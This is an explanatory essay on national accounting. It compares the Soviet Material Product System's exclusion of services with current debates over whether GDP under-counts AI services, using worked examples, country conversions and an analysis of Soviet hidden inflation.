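# The Material Product System and the under-counting of AI services in economic statistics

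## What it means for a service to go uncounted

The Material Product System (MPS) was the set of rules by which sixteen communist countries calculated their national income. The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies used it until around 1990, and China used it from 1952 to 1992. Their statisticians counted material goods and a few services that support them, such as freight and trade, but left out most other services, including health care and banking.

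Most countries now follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), the United Nations standard behind gross domestic product (GDP). Under the SNA, a haircut or a paid chatbot subscription counts as production, just as a loaf of bread does. Even so, economists keep asking where AI is in the figures. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from about $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, while GDP growth stayed moderate and the productivity statistics barely moved. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks AI could change the economy more than anything before it and still barely show up in the data, as Khanna reported in *Now you see it, now you don’t* (2026).

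Another explanation is that AI has not had much effect yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity so far looks small. Korinek and McKelvey accept that part of the answer is that effects take time to appear, but they also suspect a measurement problem. The MPS is a tempting precedent for anyone who shares that suspicion, because it was an accounting standard that omitted services for decades. No published work seems to compare the two cases, so the comparison has to start from the accounting rules.

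### The accounting terms

The production boundary determines which activities count as production. Economists usually start with the third-party criterion. As Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) explain in *AI, household time, and productivity*, an activity is production rather than leisure if a person could in principle hand it to someone else, or perhaps to an algorithm. Cooking meets this criterion because a household can hire a cook, but sleeping does not.

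The SNA leaves some production uncounted. The United Nations' *Production account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 version, excludes nearly all the services that members of a household produce for one another. It counts a nursery's childcare but not a parent's, though it accepts that the parent is producing something. The reasons it gives are practical. A family that decides to cook a meal is also deciding to eat it, with little effect on the rest of the economy, and there are usually no market prices from which to value the work. Counting such work would also make nearly every adult employed, and unemployment would disappear from the statistics. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the same standard calls the result a compromise, "but a deliberate one".

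Once an activity is inside the boundary, statisticians measure its value added, which is the producer's output minus the goods and services it bought and used up. Suppose a household pays a translation agency $100. The agency has paid an AI company $30 to use a model, and the AI company has paid a power station $10 for electricity. The three sales add up to $140, which counts the electricity three times. Value added is $70 for the agency, $20 for the AI company and $10 for the power station (assuming it buys nothing), which adds up to the $100 the household paid. GDP is this sum for a whole country, adjusted for taxes and subsidies on products. It is "gross" because statisticians don't subtract depreciation, the wear on buildings and machines.

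The agency's $30 was intermediate consumption, a purchase that a producer uses up in making something else. If the household had bought the same access for its own use, the $30 would have been final consumption. Korinek and McKelvey observe that most AI production is intermediate and "nets out" of final GDP. That phrase can mislead, because the AI company's $20 is still in the total. It just doesn't appear separately in final spending, because it is part of the price of a translation.

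Purchases that a producer uses for more than a year, such as servers, count as investment. Statisticians can also calculate GDP from spending by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. When an American company imports a $50,000 server, investment and imports both rise by $50,000, so GDP doesn't change. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) uses this to explain why the AI boom has raised GDP by less than its size would suggest. The subtraction is correct as long as foreigners made the whole server.

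Some production has no price, and for part of it statisticians impute a value, meaning that they assign one where no money changed hands. The largest imputation in the American accounts is for people who live in homes they own. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles those accounts, estimates the rent each owner could have charged a tenant, so that GDP does not fall when a tenant buys the house. The BEA also imputes a price for some banking services. If a depositor earns 1% on $10,000 while safe government securities pay 4%, it treats the $300 difference as the price of the bank's services. The drafters of the SNA insist that only the value is imputed in such cases, because the service itself took place.

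The last distinction is between nominal and real output. Nominal output is measured in current prices. Statisticians divide it by a price index, called a deflator, to get real output, or volume. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that American prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. If prices rose at that rate for a year and a company spent 13.1% more on computers, its nominal investment would rise but its real investment would stay the same.

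### Four meanings of "under-counted"

People who complain that GDP misses AI may mean any of four things, only some of which are errors in GDP.

One reason a service goes uncounted is that it lies outside the production boundary, as family cooking does today and health care did under the Material Product System (MPS). Better surveys would not help, because statisticians are following the rule when they leave it out. In *GDP Doesn't Count Love*, Wolfers (2026) gives the example of his grandmother, whose cooking, sewing and childcare added nothing to GDP, while his own family pays a grocer, a clothing chain and a childminder for much the same results. Someone who drafts a contract at home with a chatbot instead of hiring a lawyer moves work in the opposite direction, from the market to the home. To count such work, a country must either redraw the boundary or compile a supplementary account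 that leaves GDP unchanged. The United Nations encourages the supplementary account, but the obstacle is data. Coyle and colleagues point out that statistical agencies collect far less data on unpaid activity than on things people buy and sell.

A second complaint is that statisticians do not record, or do not show separately, some production that belongs inside the boundary. Illegal gambling belongs in GDP in principle, but the BEA leaves it out because nobody reports it. A much larger and newer case involves the chip designer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) follows a hypothetical chip that Nvidia designs in the United States. Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make the chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which sells the finished server to an American data centre for $50,000. American statisticians subtract the full $50,000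 as an import. They record no export for the $30,000 that Nvidia added, because the chip never left an American port and no foreigner paid explicitly for the design. Epoch AI estimates that this lowered measured American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, and the BEA confirmed the analysis. The case shows that a large sum can belong inside the boundary and still be missing from the total, but it is not evidence that AI services go unrecorded, because the missing item is the design of a physical good.

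A milder problem arises when a service is counted in GDP but not shown separately. Britain's Office for National Statistics says in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* that it cannot yet isolate AI's contribution because the standard classifications are not detailed enough. Korinek and McKelvey find AI activity scattered across data processing, cloud computing, software publishing and professional services. This scattering does not lower GDP, since a chatbot company's sales can be fully counted under "software". The thematic account that the British office proposes would rearrange the existing figures and add detail without changing headline GDP.

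Statisticians can also record spending correctly but adjust it badly for inflation, which makes real GDP wrong even though nominal GDP is right. Korinek and McKelvey cite 1999 work by the economist Jerry Hausman, who found that the American consumer price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by roughly 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones. The error could be far larger for AI. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output at a fixed level of performance falls about 94% a year, so a dollar buys roughly sixteen times as much as it did a year earlier. If statisticians assumed flat prices, unchanged spending would appear as zero real growth. However, the estimate relies on benchmark scores, and Korinek and McKelvey admit that nobody knows how closely better scores correspond to more valuable services.

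The remaining complaint, that AI benefits people by more than they pay for it, is surely true but does not show a fault in GDP. A student who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 gains $30 of what economists call consumer surplus, which GDP is not meant to include and which needs a different measure. Wolfers uses the old puzzle of water and diamonds, in which water keeps people alive but costs far less than diamonds, which are nearly useless. GDP counts both at their prices. The SNA repeats the standard warning that GDP "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of well-being".

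In practice, it is hard to separate the error from a bad deflator from consumer surplus. Suppose a subscription stays at $20 while the model behind it improves, and a rival now sells last year's quality for $5. The price of that quality has fallen by three quarters, so there is a good case for recording four times the volume per dollar, even though the customer's bill is the same. But the customer may value the improvement at much more than that, or may not notice it. The part that can be measured from market prices belongs in real GDP. The rest is surplus, and critics who add the two together will overstate what GDP has missed.

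### Three tests for the precedent

The MPS left out services, and its users eventually added them. The more alike the two cases are, the better this history supports the prediction that AI services will be left out now and added later. Three tests seem right for judging how alike they are.

The MPS excluded most services by definition, whether or not anyone paid for them. The SNA has no such rule for anything that one party supplies to another, so if paid AI services are under-counted today, the cause must be a survey gap or a deflator, and the MPS is a poor guide to either. The two systems are more alike in how they treat households, because there the SNA separates goods from services. The vegetables that a family grows for itself count as production, but the meal it cooks from them does not. The SNA justifies this on the practical ground that a family can decide to sell its vegetables after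 the harvest but cannot produce a service first and choose a buyer afterwards. This reasoning owes nothing to the Marxist idea of unproductive labour that influenced the MPS, but the effect on the figures could still be similar wherever AI moves work from firms into homes.

Does the error run in the same direction for levels and for growth? Leaving something out always lowers the level of output. What it does to growth depends on how fast the missing part is growing. If *s* is the uncounted share of true output at the start of the year, then

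true growth = measured growth + *s* × (growth of the uncounted part − measured growth).

Suppose 10% of output is uncounted and measured output grows by 3%. If the uncounted part also grows by 3%, measured growth is right, although the measured level is a tenth too low. If the uncounted part grows by 13%, true growth is 4%, so measured growth is too low. If it shrinks by 7%, true growth is 2%, so measured growth is too high. Wolfers describes a real case of overstatement, in which women moved into paid jobs in the second half of the twentieth century, work moved from the uncounted household to the counted market, and some of the recorded economic growth was only that transfer. The MPS could therefore have understated output and overstated growth in the same years, so knowing only that it missed services is not enough to tell which way uncounted AI services will bias measured growth.

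A faulty deflator does not affect the level of output in the base year, but it distorts growth after that. If a sector makes up 1% of GDP, sells only to final buyers, and has prices that fall 20 percentage points a year faster than statisticians think, measured GDP growth will be too low by about 0.2 percentage points every year, and the error in the level of real output will accumulate.

China kept the MPS for forty years, but corrections under the SNA can be much quicker. The 2008 SNA made research and development a form of investment, and the BEA adopted the change in 2013. Corrections can also stall. International guidelines already called for recording sales like Nvidia's as exports when the BEA reviewed the matter in 2014, but Epoch AI found that the BEA had still not adopted the rule as of June 2026. The 2025 SNA will take time to adopt too. The United Nations has so far published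 it only in a pre-edited version, which keeps the theoretical framework of 2008 and adds guidance on digitalization, and in September 2026 the British statistics office was still calculating GDP on the 2008 rules.

In the Nvidia case, the BEA had trouble collecting the data and faced objections that counting goods made overseas as American exports would undercut efforts to bring manufacturing home. Neither obstacle has much to do with a doctrine about which kinds of work create income. If doctrine kept services out of the MPS for so long, the system's forty years in China are weak evidence about how long an agency short of data will take to count a service.

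## How the Material Product System divided and added up the economy

Adam Smith supplied the doctrine that kept most services out of the MPS, 150 years before Soviet statisticians published accounts that applied it. In *The Wealth of Nations* he called labour productive if it added value to the thing it worked on, and unproductive if it did not. A factory worker's labour was productive because it turned materials into goods that sold for enough to cover the worker's wages and leave a profit, while a servant's was unproductive because it left behind nothing that the employer could sell. Smith thought a man grew rich by employing many factory workers and poor by keeping many servants, but he also wrote that servants' labour "has its value, and deserves its reward".

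Marx kept Smith's terms but changed the test. He argued that under capitalism, labour is productive if it earns a surplus for an employer, whatever it makes. His example was a schoolmaster who works to enrich the owner of a private school. Marx wrote that it makes no difference that the owner has put his money into a teaching factory instead of a sausage factory. He also held that buying and selling only pass existing value from one person to another, so he regarded much of commerce as unproductive, along with banking, policing and government.

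The Soviet rules look more like Smith's than Marx's. Soviet statisticians left out education, which Marx would have counted in a school that made a profit, and they counted trade, which he mostly would not have. His test could hardly have worked in the Soviet Union, where nobody earned a surplus for a capitalist. Ivanov and Ryabushkin (2021), in *On the Origin and Development of the System of National Accounts*, describe the Soviet accounts as applying Smith's concept of material production with some modifications. They contrast it with the broader concept of the English economist Alfred Marshall, who counted all goods and services as production, including those of governments and banks. Every version of the SNA has used Marshall's concept.

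Marx influenced how the system's users explained income more than what they counted. They held that labour alone creates value, whereas the theory behind the SNA holds that land and capital also contribute. The United Nations' *Elaboration of the conceptual framework for the System of National Accounts* (1986), a report on how to convert figures from one system to the other, concludes that this disagreement has little effect on what the totals include. For example, both systems count a factory's profit as part of national income, even though a Marxist would credit it to the workers alone and a Western economist would credit it partly to the machines.

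The rule also had origins outside doctrine. The Soviet Union published its first accounts of this kind in 1926, for the year 1923/24, and the economist Raymond Goldsmith argued that the preference for material production came from the statistics of the Russian Empire. The rule also suited central planners, who had to allocate steel and grain and check whether factories had met their targets. Belkindas, in the encyclopedia article *Material Product System*, says that the system served those purposes well. As late as 1989, the United Nations' *Progress report on links between the System of National Accounts* suggested that MPS concepts might be a cheap option for developing countries that needed figures for planning and had few non-material services.

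Still, the differences between the two systems that came from doctrine were hard to resolve by negotiation. The 1986 United Nations report called it unrealistic to expect the systems' fundamental concepts to converge in the foreseeable future. Ivanov (1987), in *Possibilities and Problems of Reconciliation of the SNA and the MPS*, saw the best prospects for reconciliation in what he called "incidental" differences, which arose because two groups of statisticians had worked separately.

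### Which activities created income

Statisticians who followed the MPS counted industry, agriculture, forestry and construction. They also counted communication and services that move goods or bring them to a buyer, such as freight, trade and the supply of materials to factories, and called all of these material services. They classed everything else as non-material: government, defence, banking, insurance, scientific research, housing, education, health care, culture, sport and tourism.

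The line between material and nonmaterial activity could divide a single industry. The United Nations report classifies all transport and communication as material, but Soviet statisticians counted freight toward national income and left out passenger transport. They likewise counted communication only when it served material production.

Applying the rule to a market economy produced further odd results. United Nations statisticians and Statistics Canada recalculated Canada's 1976 accounts on MPS lines. They classed restaurant meals and film production as material, but hotel rooms, amusement and recreation as non-material. An item called "business services", with output of about 3.2 billion Canadian dollars, was material, but "other business services", with output of about 3.9 billion, were non-material. It is hard to see how Smith's distinction between a factory worker and a servant could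 settle such cases.

Many Soviet factories also ran housing, sports facilities and cultural clubs for their workers. MPS statisticians always separated these activities from the factory's main business and assigned each to the material or non-material sphere. Under the SNA of the time, statisticians separated a secondary activity only if it had its own establishment. France and Hungary considered this difference a significant problem when they calculated their accounts under both systems, according to the 1989 United Nations report. Bulgaria and Finland studied it in detail in a similar exercise and found that it made little difference to the figures.

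### From net material product to GDP

The main total in the MPS was net material product (NMP), which its users simply called national income. The United Nations report gives two formulas for it. One adds up the incomes that arise in material production:

NMP = *H* + *S* + *E*

Here *H* is the primary income that households earn in material production, mostly wages. *S* is what material producers spend on non-material services, such as legal advice or banking. *E* is the rest of the enterprises' primary income, mainly profits and taxes on products. NMP is a net measure, so it excludes depreciation.

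The term *S* is surprising because an accountant who follows the SNA deducts a factory's legal fees as intermediate consumption, since the law firm's own accounts already contain the value of the advice. Under the MPS, the law firm created no value, so the money that paid the lawyers had to come from value the factory had created. Ivanov (2006), in *On Compilation of Long Term Series of GDP*, a guide to converting the old Soviet figures, explains that statisticians treated the purchase first as part of the factory's value added and then as a payment that redistributed that value to the law firm.

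The MPS also treated wages outside material production as redistributed income. Suppose a miner earns 100 roubles and pays 20 of them to a dentist. Under the SNA, the dentist has produced a service worth 20 and earned an income from it. Under the MPS, the miner produced the whole 100 and the dentist received a share. The state's taxes and the salaries it paid to teachers were further rounds of redistribution.

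The other formula calculates NMP from how output is used. It adds together the material goods and services that people and institutions consume, investment after depreciation, additions to stocks, losses, and exports less imports. Consumption includes the materials that non-material services use up, such as hospital and school supplies, which Ivanov points out were part of the population's final consumption. National income therefore included a hospital's bandages but not its nurses' work.

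To get from NMP to GDP, a statistician removes the services that material producers bought and adds what the MPS left out:

GDP = NMP − *S* + *V* + *D*

*V* is the non-material sphere's value added after depreciation, which consists of its wages, profits and taxes on production. *D* is depreciation in both spheres. *S* must be subtracted because *V* now includes the law firm's income.

The United Nations needed a figure for Soviet national product converted to the SNA to decide how much the Soviet Union should contribute to its budget. The full conversion also included smaller corrections. Ivanov deducts hotel and travel costs on business trips, which MPS statisticians treated as part of employees' pay, and adds the imputed value of banking services. Another correction reclassifies losses without changing the total. If a country made two lorries and one burned, an MPS statistician recorded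 one lorry as investment and one as a loss, while an SNA statistician would record both as investment.

Ivanov says that *S* is the hardest item to find data for, because it covers so many small payments for rented space and equipment, financial and legal services, cleaning and advertising. He concludes that some guesswork seems unavoidable. Even a statistician who had dropped the doctrine entirely would have struggled to say how much Soviet factories spent on services.

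### A factory and a service bureau

To see what the MPS left out, suppose a factory does all of an economy's material production, and 40 of the 100 it makes goes back into production as material inputs. The only other business is a bureau that provides a non-material service. It sells 10 to the factory and 10 to households, and buys its own materials from the factory.

| | Factory | Bureau |
|---|---:|---:|
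| Output | 100 | 20 |
| Material inputs | 40 | 4 |
| Services bought | 10 | 0 |
| Depreciation | 5 | 1 |
| Wages | 30 | 10 |
| Surplus | 15 | 5 |

Net material product (NMP) is the sum of the factory's wages (30), its spending on services (10) and its surplus (15), which is 55. The goods add up to the same total. The factory made 100, of which 40 went back into production and 5 made up for wear on its machines, leaving 55.

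GDP is larger, at 66. The factory contributes value added of 50 (100 less 40 of materials and 10 of services), and the bureau contributes 16 (20 less 4). The conversion formula gives the same total: 55 − 10 + 15 + 6 = 66.

The MPS figure is 11 lower than GDP, but 6 of that gap is depreciation rather than missed services. Subtracting the 6 from GDP for a fair comparison leaves a net domestic product of 60, so the MPS figure is too low by 5.

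The shortfall comes only from the households' purchase of 10 from the bureau, which the MPS leaves out. The 10 that the factory paid the bureau is included in the 55, although the accounts credit it to the factory. The loss of the households' 10 is partly offset because the MPS counts the bureau's 4 of materials and 1 of depreciation as consumption, while the SNA treats them as costs. The net loss is therefore 5.

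Who buys the bureau's services greatly affects GDP but does not affect NMP. Suppose the factory buys more from the bureau, while the bureau's output and costs and the factory's output, materials, depreciation and wages all stay the same. The factory's surplus then falls by the amount of the extra purchases.

| Who buys the bureau's 20 of services | NMP | GDP | Net domestic product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
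| The factory buys all of it | 55 | 56 | 50 |
| The factory and households buy half each | 55 | 66 | 60 |
| Households buy all of it | 55 | 76 | 70 |

NMP is 15 below net domestic product if households buy everything the bureau sells, but 5 above it if the factory does. The excess arises because the MPS counts the bureau's materials and depreciation as final consumption, although they are part of the cost of making the factory's goods. A country that used non-material services only in its factories would have had an MPS total slightly too high.

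The MPS mainly left out services to final users, meaning households and the state. This weakens the usual version of the precedent, in which it left out all services. The distinction matters for AI because most AI output is intermediate. If the bureau in this example had been an AI company, whatever it sold to the factory would have stayed in the Soviet total.

However, that protection applied only when the buyer was a material producer. If the bureau sold to a bank, NMP would exclude both the purchase and the bank's own income, since both businesses would be outside material production. The same would be true of sales to a hospital, a university or a ministry. In a modern service economy, the MPS would therefore leave out a good deal of what AI companies sell to other organisations, though not their sales to farms, factories, builders, shippers and shops.

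### What the accounts recorded about services

Services left out of NMP could still appear elsewhere in Soviet statistics. People often assume they did not, which the 1986 United Nations report calls a wrong conclusion. The MPS was a set of linked tables, called balances, and NMP was only one result of them. The material balance followed goods from production to use, including the materials and depreciation of the non-material sphere. The financial balance followed incomes as they passed between groups, including purchases and sales of non-material services. There was also some information about the costs of free services, which could help estimate their value.

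The countries that used the system later added tables on non-material services. The 1989 report describes a new balance for these services, whose designers wanted figures that other countries could compare with their own. It separated services that people paid for, free services such as those of state institutions, and services to the community as a whole, such as defence and central government. It also had a group for services supplied to enterprises, which should in time have helped to supply the missing *S*. Another new table set out the receipts and spending of organisations in the non-material sphere, and the United Nations hoped that countries could build something like production accounts from it.

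Belkindas gives Soviet statisticians much less credit. He says they neglected the non-productive sphere and had a sound and consistent set of indicators only for material production. The table of household money incomes, for instance, combined earnings from both spheres so that nobody could separate them afterwards. Ivanov adds that the Soviet authorities treated that table as strictly confidential. The two views are compatible because the United Nations was describing what the tables were designed to hold and, for the new balances, what they might hold in future, while Belkindas was describing how well the tables worked in the Soviet Union.

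The Material Product System left the work of teachers and doctors out of national income, but Soviet officials knew how many they employed and what they paid them. They had chosen to treat those salaries as redistributed income, and a statistician could later reverse that choice by rearranging and supplementing existing records. No such payroll records exist when someone drafts a contract at home with a chatbot.

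### Where data processing belonged

Whether the MPS would have excluded an AI company depends partly on how to classify data processing, which its users had not settled. The bilateral exercises between France and Hungary and between Bulgaria and Finland identified several activities that were hard to classify. The 1989 United Nations report lists data processing among them, along with advertising, news agencies, photographic studios, car parks and engineering services unconnected with construction. It describes these as minor problems and suggests that a revised handbook could define the boundary more precisely. They probably were minor at the time, when data processing was a small business.

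Soviet net material product (NMP) included information services that supported material production, so it probably counted the work of a computing centre that kept inventories for factories. It is less certain how the Soviet branch classification (OKONKh) treated computing for a bank, a ministry or a household.

If statisticians decide that the bureau does data processing and that data processing is material, the bureau's wages of 10 and surplus of 5 enter NMP. The factory's payment of 10 drops out, because it now counts as spending on a material input. NMP rises from 55 to 60, the same as net domestic product. The increase comes entirely from reclassifying the bureau, since production has not changed.

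This reclassification would count all of an AI company's sales, including those to banks and households. A chatbot subscription would be final consumption of a material service. So would a bank's payments for a model, just as a hospital's purchases of bandages counted as final consumption. The MPS would then be a poor precedent for leaving out paid AI, since even its narrow boundary would have included it.

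Much of a modern AI company's work is research rather than data processing, though, and the MPS clearly classed scientific research as non-material. Because MPS statisticians separated the activities of a single enterprise, they might have treated the computers that answer customers' questions as material production and the laboratory that designed the model as a branch that created no income. The laboratory's costs could still have entered NMP through the price of the answers, as the factory's legal fees did. If a laboratory relied on state funding and gave its models away, its costs would not have entered the total this way.

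## What leaving out services did to measured output and growth

### The gap in levels

Canada's GDP in 1976 was 195.0 billion Canadian dollars. When the United Nations and Statistics Canada recalculated that year's accounts under the Material Product System (MPS), they obtained a net material product (NMP) of 130.4 billion, or 67% of GDP. Leaving out services explains only part of the difference, because NMP also excludes depreciation.

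| Canada, 1976 | Billions of Canadian dollars |
|---|---:|
| GDP | 195.0 |
| Less depreciation | −19.4 |
| Net domestic product | 175.6 |
| Less income produced in non-material services | −62.9 |
| Plus non-material services bought by material producers | +14.8 |
| Plus business travel | +2.9 |
| NMP | 130.4 |

Net domestic product is the fair comparison for NMP, which is 45.2 billion, or 26%, lower. The gap would have been larger if NMP had also excluded the 14.8 billion of non-material services that material producers bought.

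General government produced 26.3 billion of the 62.9 billion from non-material services, finance produced 15.9 billion and owner-occupied homes produced 7.1 billion. Statisticians who follow the System of National Accounts (SNA) value government services mostly at cost and impute a rent for owner-occupied homes, because nobody buys these services in a market. More than half of the income that MPS rules removed from Canada's accounts therefore came from services without a market price, and the rest came mainly from banks, hotels and other businesses that charged their customers.

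The United Nations reported similar results for four more countries. Bulgaria and Hungary calculated GDP from their MPS accounts, while Canada, France and Finland did the reverse, so the table below restates all five on the same basis.

| | Canada, 1976 | France, 1976 | Finland, 1982 | Bulgaria, 1982 | Hungary, 1976 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NMP as % of GDP | 66.9 | 68.6 | 67.1 | 77.8 | 80.1 |
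| MPS final consumption as % of SNA final consumption | 68.4 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 97.3 | 88.7 |
| Net capital formation (MPS) as % of gross (SNA) | 53.0 | 46.1 | 39.1 | 46.7 | 50.6 |

Measured by the ratio of NMP to GDP, the choice of system mattered somewhat less in the two planned economies than in the three market ones. The contrast was much sharper for final consumption by households and government, which was almost a third smaller under MPS rules in Canada but less than 3% smaller in Bulgaria. The capital figures, which mainly reflect depreciation, show no such split between planned and market economies.

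Bulgaria's GDP was 28.5% larger than its NMP. SNA rules raised Bulgarian consumption by 2.8%, and consumption is only part of NMP, so the change in consumption can account for at most about 3 of those 28.5 percentage points. Nearly all the rest must be depreciation. In Hungary, the change in consumption accounts for at most about 13 points of the 25-point gap. For Bulgaria at least, leaving out services seems to have made little difference to the level of net output.

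MPS consumption already included the materials and depreciation of Bulgaria's schools and hospitals, so conversion to the SNA added only the rest of their cost, mostly wages. Low official prices probably also limited the increase. In China before 1978, rents on most homes were too low to cover maintenance and repairs, according to *Sources and Estimates for Historical GDP*, a chapter of a reconstruction of China's accounts published by Hitotsubashi University in Japan. When its compilers converted the old figures to GDP, they valued the service of an owner-occupied home at no more than the depreciation of the building. Canadian statisticians estimated that owner-occupied homes contributed 9.0 billion dollars to GDP in 1976, of which depreciation was 1.9 billion. Under the method used for China, the service of those homes would still have been counted in GDP, but at no more than 1.9 billion.

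According to the United Nations report of 1989, non-material services rose from 34.0% of personal consumption in the United States in 1973 to 35.8% in 1979. They made up about 60% of government consumption in those years but less than 4% of fixed investment. The figures for personal consumption are approximate. United Nations statisticians first added up household spending on rent, household operation, medical care, recreation and education, and personal care, which came to 39% to 40% of personal consumption. Those headings include some goods, so the statisticians subtracted between 4 and 5 percentage points to match more detailed tables.

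### Why growth can err in either direction

Leaving production out lowers the level of output, but it can push measured growth up or down. If the omitted activity makes up a share *s* of output and grows at a rate *h*, while everything else grows at *g*, the growth formula given earlier can be rearranged to show the error:

measured growth − true growth = *s*(*g* − *h*).

Suppose the omitted part is 25% of total output, close to the Canadian shortfall. If the counted part grows at 6% and the omitted part at 4%, measured growth is half a percentage point too high. If the two rates are swapped, it is half a point too low.

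The omitted share changes over time from its initial 25%, however. In the first case, the omitted part grows more slowly than the rest, so after twenty years it has shrunk to 19% of output and the error to 0.4 points. In the second case, it grows faster, and after twenty years it has risen to 33% of output and the error to 0.7 points. An overstatement of growth therefore tends to shrink, while an understatement increases for as long as the omitted part keeps growing faster.

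Few data are available to check this. The United Nations made detailed conversions for thirteen countries, but mostly for scattered years, because the input-output tables they required appeared only every five to ten years. The American figures are good enough for a rough test. In 1963, non-material services made up 37.2% of total final consumption. MPS statisticians would have removed those services but kept the materials and depreciation that went into them, which came to 9.4% of the total. MPS consumption would therefore have been 72.2% of the SNA figure. For 1972, the same calculation gives 68.3%. Between those years, American consumption measured under the MPS would have grown more slowly than the SNA figure, by a little over 0.6 percentage points a year.

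That growth is in current prices, so if services were also becoming more expensive relative to goods, some of the difference was inflation, and the error in real growth was smaller. Still, as the American case shows, MPS accounting would have understated growth in a country where spending was moving towards services, contrary to the common assumption that it overstated growth.

### Soviet growth and hidden inflation

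The common assumption that leaving out services inflated growth comes from the Soviet Union, where official growth was too high. Soviet statisticians reported that national income rose more than eightfold between 1928 and 1950, or about 10% a year. Harrison (2000), in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*, says mainstream Western estimates range from a twofold to a threefold rise, or 3% to 5% a year. The gap is large enough that it is natural to suspect the missing services.

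The omission of services can account for only a minor part of the gap between the official Soviet growth figure and Western estimates. Suppose that non-material services were 25% of Soviet output in 1928 and had disappeared completely by 1950. With total output in 1928 set at 100, the official figure for material production would still imply growth from 75 to 600, so total output would have risen sixfold. For total output to have risen only threefold, the top of the Western range, services would have had to make up 62.5% of output in 1928 and then disappear completely. Services were not that large in 1928, and they did not disappear.

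The figures for industry support the same conclusion. Leaving out services such as teaching and medicine has almost no effect on measured industrial production, yet the official figure showed growth of more than elevenfold over the same years, against Western estimates of three to seven times. The disagreement continued after the war. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA volume about the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union, records that the agency estimated industrial growth at 8.6% a year in 1956–59 and 6.7% in 1960–63. Soviet claims were about two points higher. With services making up a quarter of output, leaving them out would overstate total growth by two points only if they grew eight points a year more slowly than everything else.

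Harrison describes several other biases. Soviet statisticians kept using early prices as weights. The products whose output grew fastest tended to become relatively cheaper, so valuing them at their old, high prices exaggerated growth. Adding up each factory's gross output also counted the same materials at several stages of production, which could bias growth in either direction. The early figures left out small industry, which then declined while the large factories expanded. That error follows the formula *s*(*g* − *h*), with *h* below zero, but it came from omitting part of material production rather than services.

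Western economists attributed what remained to hidden inflation. Planners set targets for machinery and consumer goods in roubles, and managers could meet them more easily by raising prices than by making more. To prevent this, planners valued output at the "unchanged prices" of 1926/27. This method did not work for products that had not existed in 1926/27. In the early years, planners valued a new product at its price when mass production began, or at its average price over the first three months. These prices were high because early production runs were expensive and because prices in general had risen. The economist Abram Bergson's estimates imply that the overall price level rose threefold to more than fivefold from 1928 to 1937, depending on the weights.

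Suppose a lathe cost 100 roubles in 1926/27 and costs 300 by 1935, but planners still value it at 100. The factory that makes it then switches to a better model costing 450, and planners accept 450 as the new model's "unchanged" price. At 1935 prices, the new lathe is worth one and a half times the old one. But if the factory makes as many lathes as before, official statistics show its output rising to four and a half times its previous level. If mass production later cuts the cost of the new lathe to 350, planners still count it at 450, so each additional lathe counts for too much in the growth rate.

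Harrison blames the failure to revise the weights more than the high starting prices. A chained index, which compares neighbouring years and updates its weights each time, would have given the old lathe more weight as prices rose and the new one less as it became cheaper. Planners knew something was wrong and repeatedly asked producers to convert new prices back to 1926/27 levels. But producers looked for conversion factors as close to one as they could find, and planners could not punish them because higher authorities had banned lowering results already announced. In 1934 alone, officials in Moscow approved more than 39,000 plan prices, about 17,000 of them for machinery. Western experts concluded that this system could have produced the exaggerated totals without deliberate falsification.

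Economists still dispute the size of the exaggeration. Studies from the 1950s, such as those by Naum Jasny and Alexander Gerschenkron, typically found slower growth than studies from the 1960s, such as Bergson's, which used more data and more elaborate methods. The Russian economist Grigorii Khanin prefers the lower figures because he thinks the earlier economists had better economic intuition. Harrison rejects the idea that the lowest estimate must be the most reliable. Western economists followed a sample of representative products, and when a better machine replaced an old one, they could easily mistake part of the improvement for a price increase. In 1987, Michael Boretsky argued that the CIA's postwar figures overstated Soviet inflation for this reason.

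The estimates differ most for 1928 to 1937 and for machinery, where new products were most common. Yet machinery is a rare case in which an independent economist, Richard Moorsteen, came close to the very high official figures, even though hidden inflation would be expected to be worst there. Harrison concludes that in exceptional cases the Soviet statistics were about right or even too low.

Hidden inflation can also make the omission of services look worse than it was. Suppose statisticians report 10% growth in material production when the true rate is 5%, and services, a quarter of output, grow at 4%. Applying the formula to the reported rate gives an error of 1.5 percentage points from leaving out services, while applying it to the true rate gives an error of 0.25 points. The other five points of the gap between reported growth of 10% and true total growth of 4.75% come from hidden inflation.

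Ilya Voskoboynikov, an economist quoted by HSE University, gives two reasons for not comparing Soviet national income growth with American GDP growth. The Soviet figure left out a significant part of government and defence services, and it relied on prices set by the state. Neither adding the missing services nor correcting for inflation would be enough on its own to make the two comparable.

The Soviet record of exaggerated growth is a poor guide to what happens when a country fails to count a service. The exaggeration came from hidden inflation, which did not depend on where statisticians drew the production boundary. They could have counted all services and still exaggerated growth if they valued new machines in the same way. Hidden inflation also had the opposite effect from the price error that economists suspect in AI, where statisticians miss falling prices and so record too little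 growth. Harrison notes that Western statistics normally understate growth in this way when new products appear.

### China's two series

China allows a longer comparison of the two systems. According to *Transformation from MPS to SNA*, another chapter of the Hitotsubashi reconstruction, Chinese statisticians used the MPS from 1952 to 1984, published both national income and GDP from 1985 to 1992, and used only the SNA from 1993. The reconstruction also provides GDP figures back to 1952.

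The chapter *Main Results* reports that services grew at about the same pace as GDP between 1952 and 1995, while industry grew faster after 1970 and farming grew more slowly. If the services that the MPS left out also grew at about the same pace as GDP, *g* and *h* were nearly equal, and omitting these services would have understated the level of China's output but hardly changed its measured growth. This is only an approximation, because the chapter's service sector includes freight and trade, which the MPS counted, and the omitted services may have grown at a different rate.

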